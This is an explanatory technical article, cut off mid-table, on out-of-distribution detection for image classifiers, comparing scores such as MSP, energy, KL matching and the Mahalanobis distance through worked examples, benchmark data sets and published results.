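# Out-of-distribution detection with training-data statistics: KL matching, Mahalanobis distance, pNML and the Residual score

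## How a trained classifier can be used to spot unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising that an input differs in kind from the data a model was trained on. It matters particularly for classifiers, because a classifier assigns every input to one of a fixed list of classes, however unfamiliar the input is. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an image classifier that confidently labels a crab as "clapping" after training on no crabs. If a detector flags the input, the system using the classifier can refer it to a person or decline to answer.

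Many detectors leave the trained network as it is and compute one extra number for each input. Those that take the least computation need only the network's output. KL matching, the Mahalanobis distance, pNML (predictive normalized maximum likelihood) and the Residual score also compare the input with statistics that the user computes once from the training data and stores. Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023) point out in *GEN* that the training data of a commercial model are likely to be confidential, so it matters how much these statistics improve detection.

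### One image, from pixels to probabilities

Take one photograph. Its pixels enter a neural network, a chain of layers that each turn one list of numbers into another, and the second-to-last layer puts out the feature vector, written $z$, with $d$ entries. In BiT, a convolutional network common in this literature, $d$ is 2,048; in the Vision Transformer ViT-B/16 it is 768. The last layer is much simpler than what comes before it. It multiplies $z$ by a matrix of weights $W$ and adds a fixed vector $b$, which gives the logits, one raw score per class:

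$$l = Wz + b$$

Each logit is thus a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. The softmax function then rescales the logits to positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{l_c}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}$$

The class with the largest $p_c$ is the network's answer, and that largest value is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP. A low MSP is the field's oldest warning sign that an input may be unfamiliar. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it as a baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They also showed that the MSP is misleading when read directly as a measure of confidence. Because softmax uses an exponential, a lead of 4 between two logits makes one probability about 55 times the other. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the winning digit had an average probability of 91%. Real digits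 usually had even higher values, which is why the baseline works as well as it does.

We can work out all the scores by hand for a small example network with three features and two classes, A and B. It has 100 training points, 50 per class. The features average (2, 0, 0) for class A and (0, 2, 0) for class B. Within each class, the first two features each have a variance of 0.25 (a standard deviation of 0.5), while the third has a variance of only 0.01 (a standard deviation of 0.1). The logit for A is $2z_1$ and the logit for B is $2z_2$, so neither logit depends on the third feature.

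Four test points go through this network:

- T = (2, 0, 0), a typical point, exactly on the average of class A.
- H = (2, 0, 1), a hidden outlier. It matches T except in the third feature, where it sits ten standard deviations out.
- M = (1, 1, 0), halfway between the two classes.
- F = (6, 0, 0), a distant point in the direction of class A, eight standard deviations beyond that class's average.

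### What counts as out-of-distribution

In-distribution (ID) data are inputs of the kind in the training set. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from outside that distribution, which in image classification mostly means that its true class is not among the training classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) formally defines one distribution as OOD with respect to another if, for any fraction short of the whole, some region contains that much of the first distribution and practically none of the second. Pictures of cars are OOD for a data set of labelled animals. A detector that flags a blurred photograph of a dog has made an error by this definition, because the correct label is still "dog".

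Some OOD inputs are much harder to detect than others. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the same benchmark, separates near-OOD inputs, which differ from the training data only in meaning, from far-OOD inputs, which also come from a visibly different domain. A good near-OOD example, from *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019), is a T-Rex given to a classifier that has a class for triceratops. A close-up of a bare texture would be far-OOD.

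### Scores, thresholds and two measures of success

A detector gives each input a single OOD score. Here, a higher score means the input is more likely to be OOD, though many papers use the opposite sign. The detector flags inputs that score above a threshold and accepts the rest. The threshold is usually set to accept 95% of a set of ID inputs, which requires no OOD examples.

Suppose twenty ID inputs have the scores 1, 2, 3, ..., 20, and five OOD inputs have the scores 8.5, 18.5, 19.5, 25 and 30. A threshold of 19 accepts nineteen of the twenty ID inputs, or 95%. It also accepts the OOD inputs at 8.5 and 18.5. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted at this threshold, so here it is 2 out of 5, or 40%. A lower FPR95 is better.

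AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It can be calculated without drawing the curve, because it equals the chance that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, with a tie counting as half. The example has 100 such pairs. The OOD input with a score of 8.5 scores higher in 8 of its pairs, the next one in 18, and the others in 19, 20 and 20, so AUROC is 85%. Guessing gives 50%.

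AUROC and FPR95 can change by quite different amounts. If the OOD input with a score of 18.5 had scored 19.5 instead, AUROC would rise only from 85% to 86%, while FPR95 would fall from 40% to 20%.

Papers also define FPR95 in two ways. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) uses the definition above, while Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs as the positives. Their FPR95 is therefore the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD ones. For the original twenty-five scores, this is 60%, because catching all five OOD inputs also means flagging the twelve ID inputs that score above 8.5. AUROC is the same under either definition.

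Neither measure depends on how common OOD inputs are, which matters a good deal in practice. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD and a detector has an FPR95 of 40%. It flags 60 of the OOD inputs. Because its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, it also flags 5% of the other 9,900, or 495. Roughly nine in ten alarms are therefore false. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that AUROC is not ideal when the two groups differ greatly in size, and they also reported the area under the precision-recall curve.

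### The test sets

The large-scale comparisons use ImageNet-1K as ID data. It has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, many of them closely related, such as breeds of terrier. The OOD images come from a handful of sets. The last column of the table comes from *In or Out?*, for which Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) looked through 400 random images from each of the older sets and counted those that actually show an object from an ImageNet-1K class.

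| Test set | Images | Contents | Group in OpenOOD v1.5 | Images that are really ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImage-O | 17,632 | varied Flickr photographs | far-OOD | 4.9% |
| Textures | 5,640 | 47 kinds of pattern | far-OOD | 25.6% |
| iNaturalist | 10,000 | 110 classes of plant | far-OOD | 2.5% |
| ImageNet-O | 2,000 | images that fooled a ResNet-50 | not used | 20.2% |
| SSB-hard | 49,000 | 980 classes close in meaning to ImageNet-1K | near-OOD | 41.6% |
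| NINCO | 5,879 | 64 classes, every image inspected | near-OOD | none, by design |

The differences in the last column come from how people chose the images. SSB-hard comes from *Open-Set Recognition* (2021), which ranks classes of the larger ImageNet-21K collection by their distance from the ImageNet-1K classes in WordNet, a tree of word meanings, and takes a thousand of the nearest (OpenOOD keeps 980). Nobody checked the individual images, and neighbouring labels in WordNet often overlap. The iNaturalist subset, from *MOS* (2021), also relies on labels, but plant species are easier to keep apart from ImageNet's classes. For OpenImage-O, Wang and colleagues showed human labelers each candidate image with the ten ImageNet classes that a classifier rated most likely, and kept the image only if at least two labelers agreed that it belonged to none of them. They also dropped four categories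 from Textures that coincide with ImageNet classes, including "honeycombed", which left 5,160 images. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein found that a fifth of these were still ID.

Contamination on this scale limits how well any detector can score. If 41.6% of SSB-hard is ID, and those images score like other ID images, even a perfect detector would have an FPR95 of about 40% and an AUROC of about 79%. Contamination can also make a better model rank below a worse one. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a flying fox photographed with oranges, an ImageNet class, in the background. A Vision Transformer recognises the oranges with enough confidence for the image to pass as ID, which the evaluation counts as a failure. A weaker ResNet-50 predicts "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, which counts as a correct detection.

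ImageNet-O has a different problem, which is that it is biased against MSP. Hendrycks and colleagues collected ImageNet images from outside the 1,000 classes and kept those to which a ResNet-50 gave a confident wrong label. These are the images on which MSP fails, so the test is hard but doesn't compare MSP fairly with other methods. Zhang and colleagues object to the set for this reason.

OpenOOD v1.5 uses 45,000 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images as ID test data. Earlier papers had tuned detectors on the test images, so the benchmark reserves the other 5,000, along with 1,763 images held out from OpenImage-O, for tuning. The classifiers are publicly available pre-trained networks. Results are reported as average AUROC, separately for near-OOD and far-OOD sets. ImageNet's thousand classes are so varied that Zhang and colleagues saw no clear way to separate near from far by meaning, so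 they classified each OOD set by how badly detectors did on it. Near-OOD detection on ImageNet is therefore harder partly by construction. The benchmark's roughly forty methods include KL matching and the Mahalanobis distance but not pNML. The Residual score appears only as part of ViM, a combined method.

*Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026), for example, still uses the same sets. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) proposes a stricter setup that splits the classes under each parent in the WordNet tree into an ID half and an OOD half.

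### Scores that need only the output

The OOD score based on MSP is the negative of the top probability, so a lower top probability gives a higher score. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) noticed in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* that this goes wrong when there are many similar classes. The classifier may spread its probability for an ordinary terrier over several breeds, and the low top probability then makes the image look unfamiliar. They proposed using the negative of the maximum logit instead, because a high logit for a similar class does not lower the maximum. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, the change made almost no difference (90.22% AUROC against 90.08%), so its value was not recognized until they tried it on larger problems.

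The softmax discards something else too. Add 10 to every logit and the probabilities do not change at all. The energy score keeps this overall level by using all the logits before the softmax:

$$E = -\log \sum_c e^{l_c}$$

Large logits make the energy very negative, so a higher energy means an input is more likely to be OOD. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the same direction. Liu, Owens and colleagues derive that the logarithm of MSP equals the energy plus the maximum logit. ID inputs tend to have lower energy and a higher maximum logit, so the two terms partly cancel, and MSP loses part of the signal in each. In one example, an ID image from CIFAR-10 and an OOD photograph of a house number had MSPs of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

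GEN goes back to the softmax output and measures how far it is from a clean one-class answer. It is a generalized entropy, a measure of spread:

$$G = \sum_c p_c^{\gamma}(1-p_c)^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = 0.1$$

The small exponent makes the score very sensitive to small probabilities. A class with a probability of 0.001 adds about 0.5 to the sum, whereas it would add about 0.007 to the ordinary (Shannon) entropy. But very unlikely classes also count. A probability of one in a million still adds 0.25, and nine hundred of those would outweigh all the other terms, so when there are 1,000 classes the sum includes only the 100 largest probabilities.

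The table below shows the four quantities for the worked example. A low value in the MSP or maximum-logit column, or a high value in either of the other two, suggests that the input is unfamiliar.

| Point | Logits | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy | GEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T, typical | 4, 0 | 0.982 | 4 | −4.02 | 1.34 |
| H, hidden outlier | 4, 0 | 0.982 | 4 | −4.02 | 1.34 |
| M, in between | 2, 2 | 0.5 | 2 | −2.69 | 1.74 |
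| F, distant | 12, 0 | 0.999994 | 12 | −12.00 | 0.60 |

All four scores rank M as the most suspicious point. They also rank F as more familiar than T, although no training point is near F. This happens because moving further out in the direction of class A only raises the logit of A. None of the scores can separate H from T.

### What the last layer leaves out

H and T tie on any score computed from the logits, because the last layer gives the third feature a weight of zero and changing that feature changes neither logit. Directions in feature space that don't affect the logits make up the null space of the weight matrix. A network with more features than classes always has some. BiT maps 2,048 features to 1,000 logits, so at least 1,048 independent directions in its feature space have no effect on the output.

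*Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* (2020) bases a test on this fact. As Wang and colleagues formulate it, the test divides the length of the part of $z$ that affects the logits by the length of $z$. A low ratio suggests an outlier. The ratio is 1 for T and $2/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.89, for H, so the weights alone give some reason to suspect that H is an outlier. But only the training data can show whether a value of 1 on the third feature is unusual. If the training points had ranged from −3 to 3 on that feature, H would be ordinary.

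The argument is weaker for networks such as ViT-B/16, which has 768 features and 1,000 classes. Its last layer need not discard any direction in feature space, though it may give some directions very small weights. In the GEN paper, Liu and colleagues also cite neural collapse, a hypothesis that late in training the features contain very little information that the logits do not. If that held exactly, feature statistics would add almost nothing to the logits. How closely it holds in practice is an empirical question.

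### What the four detectors keep from the training data

The statistics are mostly averages. A class mean is the average feature vector of one class. A covariance matrix describes how points scatter around their mean. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the individual features, and the other entries show whether two features tend to rise and fall together. If the classes scatter in roughly the same way, one can subtract the class mean from each training point and compute a single matrix, called the shared covariance, from all the resulting points. In the worked example, this matrix has 0.25, 0.25 and 0.01 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

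Real features vary together, so the cloud of training points lies at an angle to the feature axes. The cloud's own axes are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix stretches it. For a covariance matrix, the eigenvalue is the variance of the points along that direction. A cigar-shaped cloud has one large eigenvalue, for its long axis, and small ones for the axes across it. In the worked example, the features don't vary together, so the eigenvectors are the three feature axes.

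One can also average squares and products measured from zero instead of from the class means. The result is what the pNML literature calls the correlation matrix of the features. In the example, half of the points have a first feature around 2 and half around 0, so its average square is 0.25 plus 2, which makes 2.25. The second feature gives the same, and the third stays at 0.01. (Engineers call this average square along a direction its energy, which has nothing to do with the energy score.)

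For each class, KL matching stores a template, which is the average softmax output over the training inputs that the model assigns to that class. It keeps no features. The Mahalanobis distance uses the class means and the shared covariance, and pNML uses the correlation matrix. The Residual score uses the principal subspace, spanned by the $D$ directions in which the training features have the most energy. Wang and colleagues set $D$ to 1,000 for BiT, and in the worked example $D = 2$ gives the plane of the first two features. Of the four methods, only the Mahalanobis distance requires the true labels of the training inputs.

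## KL matching: comparing a prediction with the usual prediction for each class

MSP becomes less reliable when a classifier has to choose between many similar classes. *Predicted Embedding Power Regression for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Gebhardt and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment from *MOS* in which the FPR95 of MSP rose from 17.3% with 50 classes to 76.9% with 1,000. Hendrycks and colleagues noticed that some classes usually get confident predictions and others usually don't, and that the shape of the whole softmax output often depends on the class.

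KL matching uses that pattern. A prediction that spreads probability over several classes counts as familiar if the classifier usually spreads it in the same way. The method appears only in the appendix of their paper, as a check on the intuition behind the maximum logit.

### From average predictions to a score

To build the class templates, the user runs a set of ID inputs through the classifier and averages the softmax outputs separately for each predicted class:

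$$d_k = \text{average of } p(x) \text{ over the inputs } x \text{ with } \arg\max_c p_c(x) = k$$

A classifier with 1,000 classes gets 1,000 templates, each of which is a list of 1,000 probabilities. The original method takes the inputs from a validation set. Training images also work, but networks tend to be more confident on images they have already trained on, so the templates may come out too sharp. (On ImageNet the validation images usually double as ID test data, so a fair test needs either a separate split or the training images.)

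The score of a new input with softmax output $p$ is its distance from the closest template:

$$\min_k \, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, d_k), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, d) = \sum_c p_c \log \frac{p_c}{d_c}$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose a classifier has three classes, with templates (0.60, 0.35, 0.05) for Norfolk terrier, (0.35, 0.60, 0.05) for Norwich terrier and (0.02, 0.02, 0.96) for volcano. One image produces the output (0.55, 0.40, 0.05) and another (0.55, 0.05, 0.40). MSP is 0.55 for both. KL matching gives the first image a score of 0.006, because this classifier usually splits its probability between the two breeds on terrier images. The second image gets 0.69, because no template splits most of its probability between a terrier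 and a volcano.

KL divergence isn't symmetric, so the order of $p$ and $d$ matters. Here the terms are weighted by the new input's probabilities, $p$, so the score rises steeply when the classifier gives substantial probability to a class whose probability in the template is near zero, as with the volcano. It rises much less when the classifier leaves out an alternative that the template includes. When the classifier gives class $k$ a probability of 1, only one term remains, and the divergence from that class's template is $-\log d_{k,k}$, where $d_{k,k}$ is the template's probability for class $k$.

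This is still a problem for classes with low-confidence templates. A clear photograph to which the classifier gives a Norfolk terrier probability of essentially 1 scores 0.51, not far below the score for the mixture of terrier and volcano. This happens because the template averages very confident and less confident predictions, and may not closely resemble either kind.

### The four test points

In the worked example from the previous section, a typical point of class A has a top probability of 0.982. Some training points lie closer to the boundary between the classes and lower the average, so the templates are about (0.95, 0.05) for A and (0.05, 0.95) for B.

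| Point | Softmax output | KL from template A | KL from template B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T, typical | 0.982, 0.018 | 0.014 | 2.85 | 0.014 |
| H, hidden outlier | 0.982, 0.018 | 0.014 | 2.85 | 0.014 |
| M, in between | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| F, distant | 0.999994, 0.000006 | 0.051 | 3.00 | 0.051 |

M stands out, as it did with the four scores that need only the output. Those scores all ranked F as more familiar than T. KL matching ranks F as slightly less familiar, but the difference is too small to be of much use. If the features in each class follow a bell curve, the threshold that accepts 95% of ID points is about 0.08, so the detector would still accept F. Moving F further out would not change this, because its score can never exceed $-\log 0.95$, or 0.051. If the divergence were reversed to $\mathrm{KL}(d_k \,\|\, p)$, F would score 0.40 and M 0.49.

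H ties with T once more, because the templates describe only the classifier's outputs.

### The original experiments

Hendrycks and colleagues tested the method on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K and another trained on Places365, a collection of photographs in 365 scene categories. They used artificial images as well as real ones as OOD inputs. In Rademacher noise every pixel takes one of two extreme values at random, and "blobs" are computer-generated shapes. LSUN is another collection of scenes. The AUROC values with ImageNet as ID data were:

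| OOD images | MSP | Maximum logit | KL matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Rademacher noise | 89% | 98% | 93% |
| Blobs | 80% | 79% | 99% |
| Textures | 80% | 87% | 85% |
| LSUN | 75% | 77% | 79% |
| Places365 | 79% | 83% | 79% |
| Mean, as published | 85.2% | 87.2% | 88.7% |

(The published mean for MSP doesn't match its six rows, which average 83.8%.)

KL matching has the best mean only because of its result on the blobs. Without them, the maximum logit averages 89.0% and KL matching 86.8%. On the three sets of real photographs, the maximum logit averages 82.3% and KL matching 81.0%. With Places365 as ID data, the two methods tie at 85.8%, well above MSP's 76.0%.

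KL matching does better on the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the highest-scoring inputs are nearly all OOD. On Textures, LSUN and Places365, it reached 48%, 38% and 46%, against 36%, 22% and 32% for the maximum logit. Someone who can check only the highest-scoring inputs might therefore prefer KL matching, even if both methods had the same AUROC.

Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless used the maximum logit in the rest of the paper. They judged that the two methods performed similarly, and KL matching is less convenient and needs extra data. The maximum logit can also be used on images with several correct labels, which they tested, while KL matching is for classifiers that choose one class per image.

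### Labels and software

Sources disagree on whether KL matching needs class labels. The original version does not, because it groups inputs by predicted class, but the GEN paper by Liu and colleagues lists KL matching among the methods that require labels for the in-distribution data.

The same confusion appears in pytorch-ood, a library of OOD detectors for PyTorch. According to the documentation in *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.klmatching*, the method needs no class labels, but the fitting function groups the outputs by the labels the user supplies. Another version of pytorch-ood computes the predicted classes during fitting but still groups by the supplied labels. To reproduce the original method, the user has to pass in the predicted classes as the labels.

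Grouping outputs by true label instead of predicted class produces somewhat different templates, because each class's template then averages over all images of that class, including those the classifier gets wrong. If the classifier labels 80% of held-out images correctly, a fifth of the outputs move to a different group. The difference should be smaller on training images, where classifiers make fewer mistakes.

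Sources also differ on which templates to compare an output with, and this can change the score much more. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it with every template and take the minimum. Liu and colleagues describe the method the same way, as does *ATS Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Enhancing Out of Distribution Detection Methods* (Krumpl, 2024). The pytorch-ood library instead compares the output only with the template of the predicted class.

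In the worked example, both versions give the same scores. They can differ when one class's template spreads its probability across classes and a neighbouring class's template concentrates it on one. For example, the templates could be (0.55, 0.45) for class A and (0.02, 0.98) for class B, with an output of (0.45, 0.55). The predicted class is B, but the output's divergence is 1.08 from B's template and only 0.02 from A's. The original method uses the smaller divergence and would accept the input, while the library's version uses the divergence from B's template and would probably flag it. Published results for "KL matching" are comparable only if they use the same version.

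### Cost and rarely predicted classes

The number of stored probabilities grows with the square of the number of classes, and so does the work per input if the detector compares each input with every template. Yang and colleagues consider this no problem for 1,000 classes but prohibitive for tens of thousands.

For 1,000 classes, the templates contain a million numbers, or 4 megabytes at four bytes each. Comparing an output with all of them takes about a million multiplications, half as many as BiT's last layer. For 20,000 classes, the templates would occupy 1.6 gigabytes, and the comparison would take about ten times as many multiplications as a last layer of that size. This is a burden, but perhaps not yet prohibitive. Comparing the output with only the predicted class's template avoids most of the computation, but all the templates must still be stored.

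A class that the classifier never predicts on the ID set has no template. pytorch-ood can only use the predicted class's template, so the program stops with an error if the classifier later predicts that class for an input. The original method can still use the other templates.

A class with only two or three predictions still gets a template, but an unreliable one. If those predictions were confident, the template has extremely small probabilities for most other classes, which can produce large log ratios in the divergence. Suppose the model assigns 5% to a class on a new image, and the template's value for that class is one in a million. That term adds 0.54 to the divergence. If more predictions had raised the template's value to one in a thousand, the term would add only 0.20. Rarely predicted classes are therefore likely to produce more false alarms.

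### Results from 2025 and 2026

KL matching now appears mostly as a baseline for newer methods, and it has not done especially well. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet to compare it with their own score, LogitGap, in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*. LogitGap averages the differences between the largest logit and the others. Each cell gives AUROC, then FPR95, which here is the share of OOD images accepted.

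| OOD set | MSP | Maximum logit | KL matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 73.2% / 73.6% | 72.5% / 76.2% | 71.4% / 84.7% |
| NINCO | 82.1% / 54.1% | 80.4% / 59.5% | 81.9% / 60.3% |
| iNaturalist | 91.7% / 29.6% | 91.2% / 30.6% | 90.8% / 38.5% |
| Textures | 87.2% / 50.6% | 88.4% / 46.1% | 84.7% / 52.4% |
| OpenImage-O | 88.9% / 37.4% | 89.2% / 37.9% | 87.3% / 48.9% |
| Average | 84.6% / 49.1% | 84.3% / 50.1% | 83.2% / 57.0% |

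KL matching does worse than MSP on every set by both measures. The gap in average AUROC is only 1.4 points, but the gap in FPR95 is 8 points. The ID images with the highest scores determine the FPR95 threshold. Very clear photographs of easily confused classes may partly explain the larger FPR95 gap, since KL matching gives them scores that are too high.

The result was worse when the ID data was CIFAR-100, a set of tiny images in 100 classes. Liang and colleagues found an average FPR95 of 73.7% for KL matching and 57.4% for MSP. When the OOD images came from CIFAR-10, which closely resembles CIFAR-100, the figures were 84.8% and 58.9%. KL matching beat MSP only on photographs of house numbers, with an FPR95 of 50.3% against 59.1%.

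Results on newer classifiers are more mixed. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collects 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that belong to none of the 1,000 classes, such as a black-footed cat labelled as a lynx. Because these images come from the same collection as the ID data, a detector can't rely on differences in photographic style. Of the eight classifiers tested, KL matching had a higher AUROC than MSP on four and a lower FPR95 on three of the other four, so it never beat MSP on both measures. Rozumnyi and colleagues estimate that, with so few OOD images, the standard error of an FPR95 is up to two points, which is as large as some of these differences.

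KL matching's best result there was on EVA-02, the most accurate of the eight classifiers. It reached an AUROC of 80.1%, compared with 74.4% for MSP, 72.0% for the maximum logit and 77.9% for GEN. But its FPR95 on EVA-02 was the worst of the four, at 75.4%. It ranked random pairs of ID and OOD images correctly more often than the other methods, but too many ID images had very high scores.

In *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), a score labelled "KL", which is probably KL matching, beats the maximum logit by a much larger margin. The model was CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with written class names. On ImageNet-54, a smaller ImageNet-based test, the KL score had an AUROC of 93.1% and the maximum logit 81.5%. But CLIP's counterpart of MSP reached 93.4% without templates, so the gain seems to come from the softmax.

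Templates may also become less useful as the classifier gets worse. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning* (2026) tests models that learn the 200 bird species of the CUB-200 data set in successive batches. With an ordinary last layer and the species split into five batches, KL matching had an AUROC of 82.9%, compared with 79.3% for MSP. With twenty batches, classification accuracy dropped from 73.9% to 61.7%, and KL matching fell to 72.7%, below MSP at 79.6%. The maximum logit beat KL matching in both cases.

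## Mahalanobis distance: how far the features lie from the nearest class

The Mahalanobis distance uses the feature vector, so it can detect deviations that don't show up in the classifier's output. It measures how far an input's features lie from the average of a class, with each deviation measured in units of the usual spread in that direction. For example, an adult who is 10 centimetres taller than average is unremarkable, but feet 10 centimetres longer than average would be extraordinary, because foot length varies much less than height.

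For a single feature with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the squared distance is $(z-\mu)^2/\sigma^2$. If several features vary independently, their terms simply add up. If the features vary together, the inverse of the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ does the same job along the cloud's own axes:

$$(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu) = \sum_i \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

Here $y_i$ is the deviation along the $i$-th eigenvector of $\Sigma$, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the training points along it.

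Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, turned this distance into an OOD score. From the feature vectors of the $N$ training images, the user computes the class means $\mu_c$ and the shared covariance:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N} \sum_c \sum_{i \text{ in class } c} (z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^\top$$

The user inverts this matrix once and stores the result. The score of a new input is its distance from the nearest class:

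$$\min_c \,(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c)$$

Strictly speaking this is the squared distance, but leaving out the square root does not change the ranking.

### The four test points

In the worked example, the inverse of the shared covariance has 4, 4 and 100 on its diagonal. A deviation of 1 in either of the first two features therefore adds 4 to the score, while the same deviation in the third adds 100.

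| Point | Distance from class A | Distance from class B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, typical | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| H, hidden outlier | 100 | 132 | 100 |
| M, in between | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| F, distant | 64 | 160 | 64 |

The Mahalanobis distance clearly flags H and F, which the output scores and KL matching accept. If the features in each class follow a bell curve, 95% of ID points score below about 7.8 (the distances follow a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, one per feature). The detector only just catches M, since nearly 5% of ID points would score higher, although M was the most suspicious point for every score based on the output.

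The same deviation is harder to detect in real feature vectors, which have far more than three entries. Under the same bell-curve assumption, each feature adds 1 to an ordinary input's score on average. With BiT's 2,048 features, ordinary scores would average 2,048 with a standard deviation of 64, and the threshold would be about 2,154. If an OOD input had ordinary scatter in every direction plus M's deviation, which adds 8, the detector would flag it about 6% of the time, hardly more often than it flags an ID input. With H's deviation, which adds 100, the detector would flag it a little less than half the time. To be flagged reliably, an OOD input has to be slightly unusual in a great many directions or extremely unusual in a few.

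### Why Gaussian features seemed plausible

The score models the features of each class as a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional version of a bell curve, with the same shape for every class. Training a network does not force the features to take this form, but Lee and colleagues justified the assumption with a property of the softmax.

Suppose that each class really is Gaussian with mean $\mu_c$ and shared covariance $\Sigma$. Apart from a constant, the logarithm of the density of class $c$ is minus half the squared distance, which expands to

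$$-\tfrac{1}{2} z^\top \Sigma^{-1} z + \mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} z - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu_c$$

To get the probability of a class, Bayes' rule multiplies its density by the share $\pi_c$ of inputs in that class and divides by the total over all classes. The first of the three terms is the same for every class, so it cancels, and what remains is

$$P(c \mid z) = \frac{e^{w_c^\top z + b_c}}{\sum_j e^{w_j^\top z + b_j}}, \qquad w_c = \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c, \quad b_c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log \pi_c$$

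This is a linear layer followed by a softmax, as in an ordinary classifier's output. If each class had its own covariance, the first term would not cancel and the logits would contain squares and products of the features.

So if the features were Gaussian with a shared covariance, a softmax classifier would have the right form to classify them. This makes the assumption plausible, but using a softmax classifier doesn't imply that the features are Gaussian. The class probabilities would keep the same form if the cancelled term were replaced with almost any other function of $z$ that is the same for all classes, so many non-Gaussian feature distributions are compatible with the same classifier. The softmax output contains no information about the cancelled term, which matters most for OOD detection because it makes the density fall as $z$ moves far away in any direction.

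Lee and colleagues also offered some experimental support for the Gaussian assumption. They assigned each test image to the class with the nearest mean in Mahalanobis distance, and this was about as accurate as the softmax on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographed house numbers). But this mostly shows that the classes are well separated, and classes don't have to be Gaussian to be well separated.

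In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) tested the assumption more directly on ImageNet classifiers. They measured how much the variance of a single class differs from the shared variance, averaged over all directions and classes. The mean squared relative difference was 0.26 for SwinV2 and 0.24 for DeiT3, both transformers, so a class's variance typically differed from the shared variance by about half. For a ViT-B/16 trained with a carefully chosen recipe, it was 0.05, which corresponds to a typical difference of about a fifth. The features of SwinV2 and DeiT3 also had many more extreme values than a Gaussian would produce, while the ViT's features were close to Gaussian.

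The detector works better when the assumption is closer to true. On NINCO, its FPR95 was 31.3% with the ViT and 58.2% with SwinV2, although SwinV2 is the more accurate classifier (87.1% against 84.5%). Müller and Hein saw the same heavy tails in other networks where the score does badly, and propose rescaling all feature vectors to the same length to reduce the mismatch.

### The full system of 2018

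Lee and colleagues computed a distance at the end of every block of layers, not just in the last layer's feature space, and their detector used all of these distances. Each block had its own class means and its own covariance, shared across the classes. An earlier layer outputs a grid of values for each channel, so they first averaged each grid to a single number.

They also altered the image slightly before measuring the distance:

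$$\hat{x} = x - \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, d(x)\big)$$

where $d(x)$ is the distance from the nearest class mean. The gradient shows how the distance responds to each pixel, so this step moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that brings the features closer to that class. The idea comes from ODIN, an earlier refinement of MSP that perturbs the image in a similar way and divides the logits by a large constant before the softmax. It helps if ID images move towards their class more readily than OOD images do.

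Finally, a logistic regression combined the distances into a single score, with one learned weight per layer. For each pair of ID and OOD sets, Lee and colleagues set aside 1,000 images from each set to train these weights and choose $\varepsilon$ from eleven values. The results below are for a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD set.

| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 89.9% | 67.5% |
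| ODIN | 96.7% | 13.5% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer only | 93.9% | 45.5% |
| with perturbed images | 98.3% | 7.7% |
| with all layers | 98.4% | 8.6% |
| with both | 99.1% | 3.6% |

The plain last-layer distance performs better than MSP but much worse than ODIN. With either addition it beats ODIN, and adding the other halves the remaining errors.

### The trouble with tuned weights

A user can't normally collect 1,000 examples of the unfamiliar inputs that a system will meet, so Lee and colleagues ran a second version of the experiment that used adversarial images for tuning instead of OOD images. Adversarial images are ID images altered to make the classifier fail. The next table compares the two versions for the ResNet. Each cell gives AUROC, then FPR95. TinyImageNet is a collection of small images from ImageNet.

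| Trained on | OOD set | MSP | Tuned on the same OOD set | Tuned on adversarial images |
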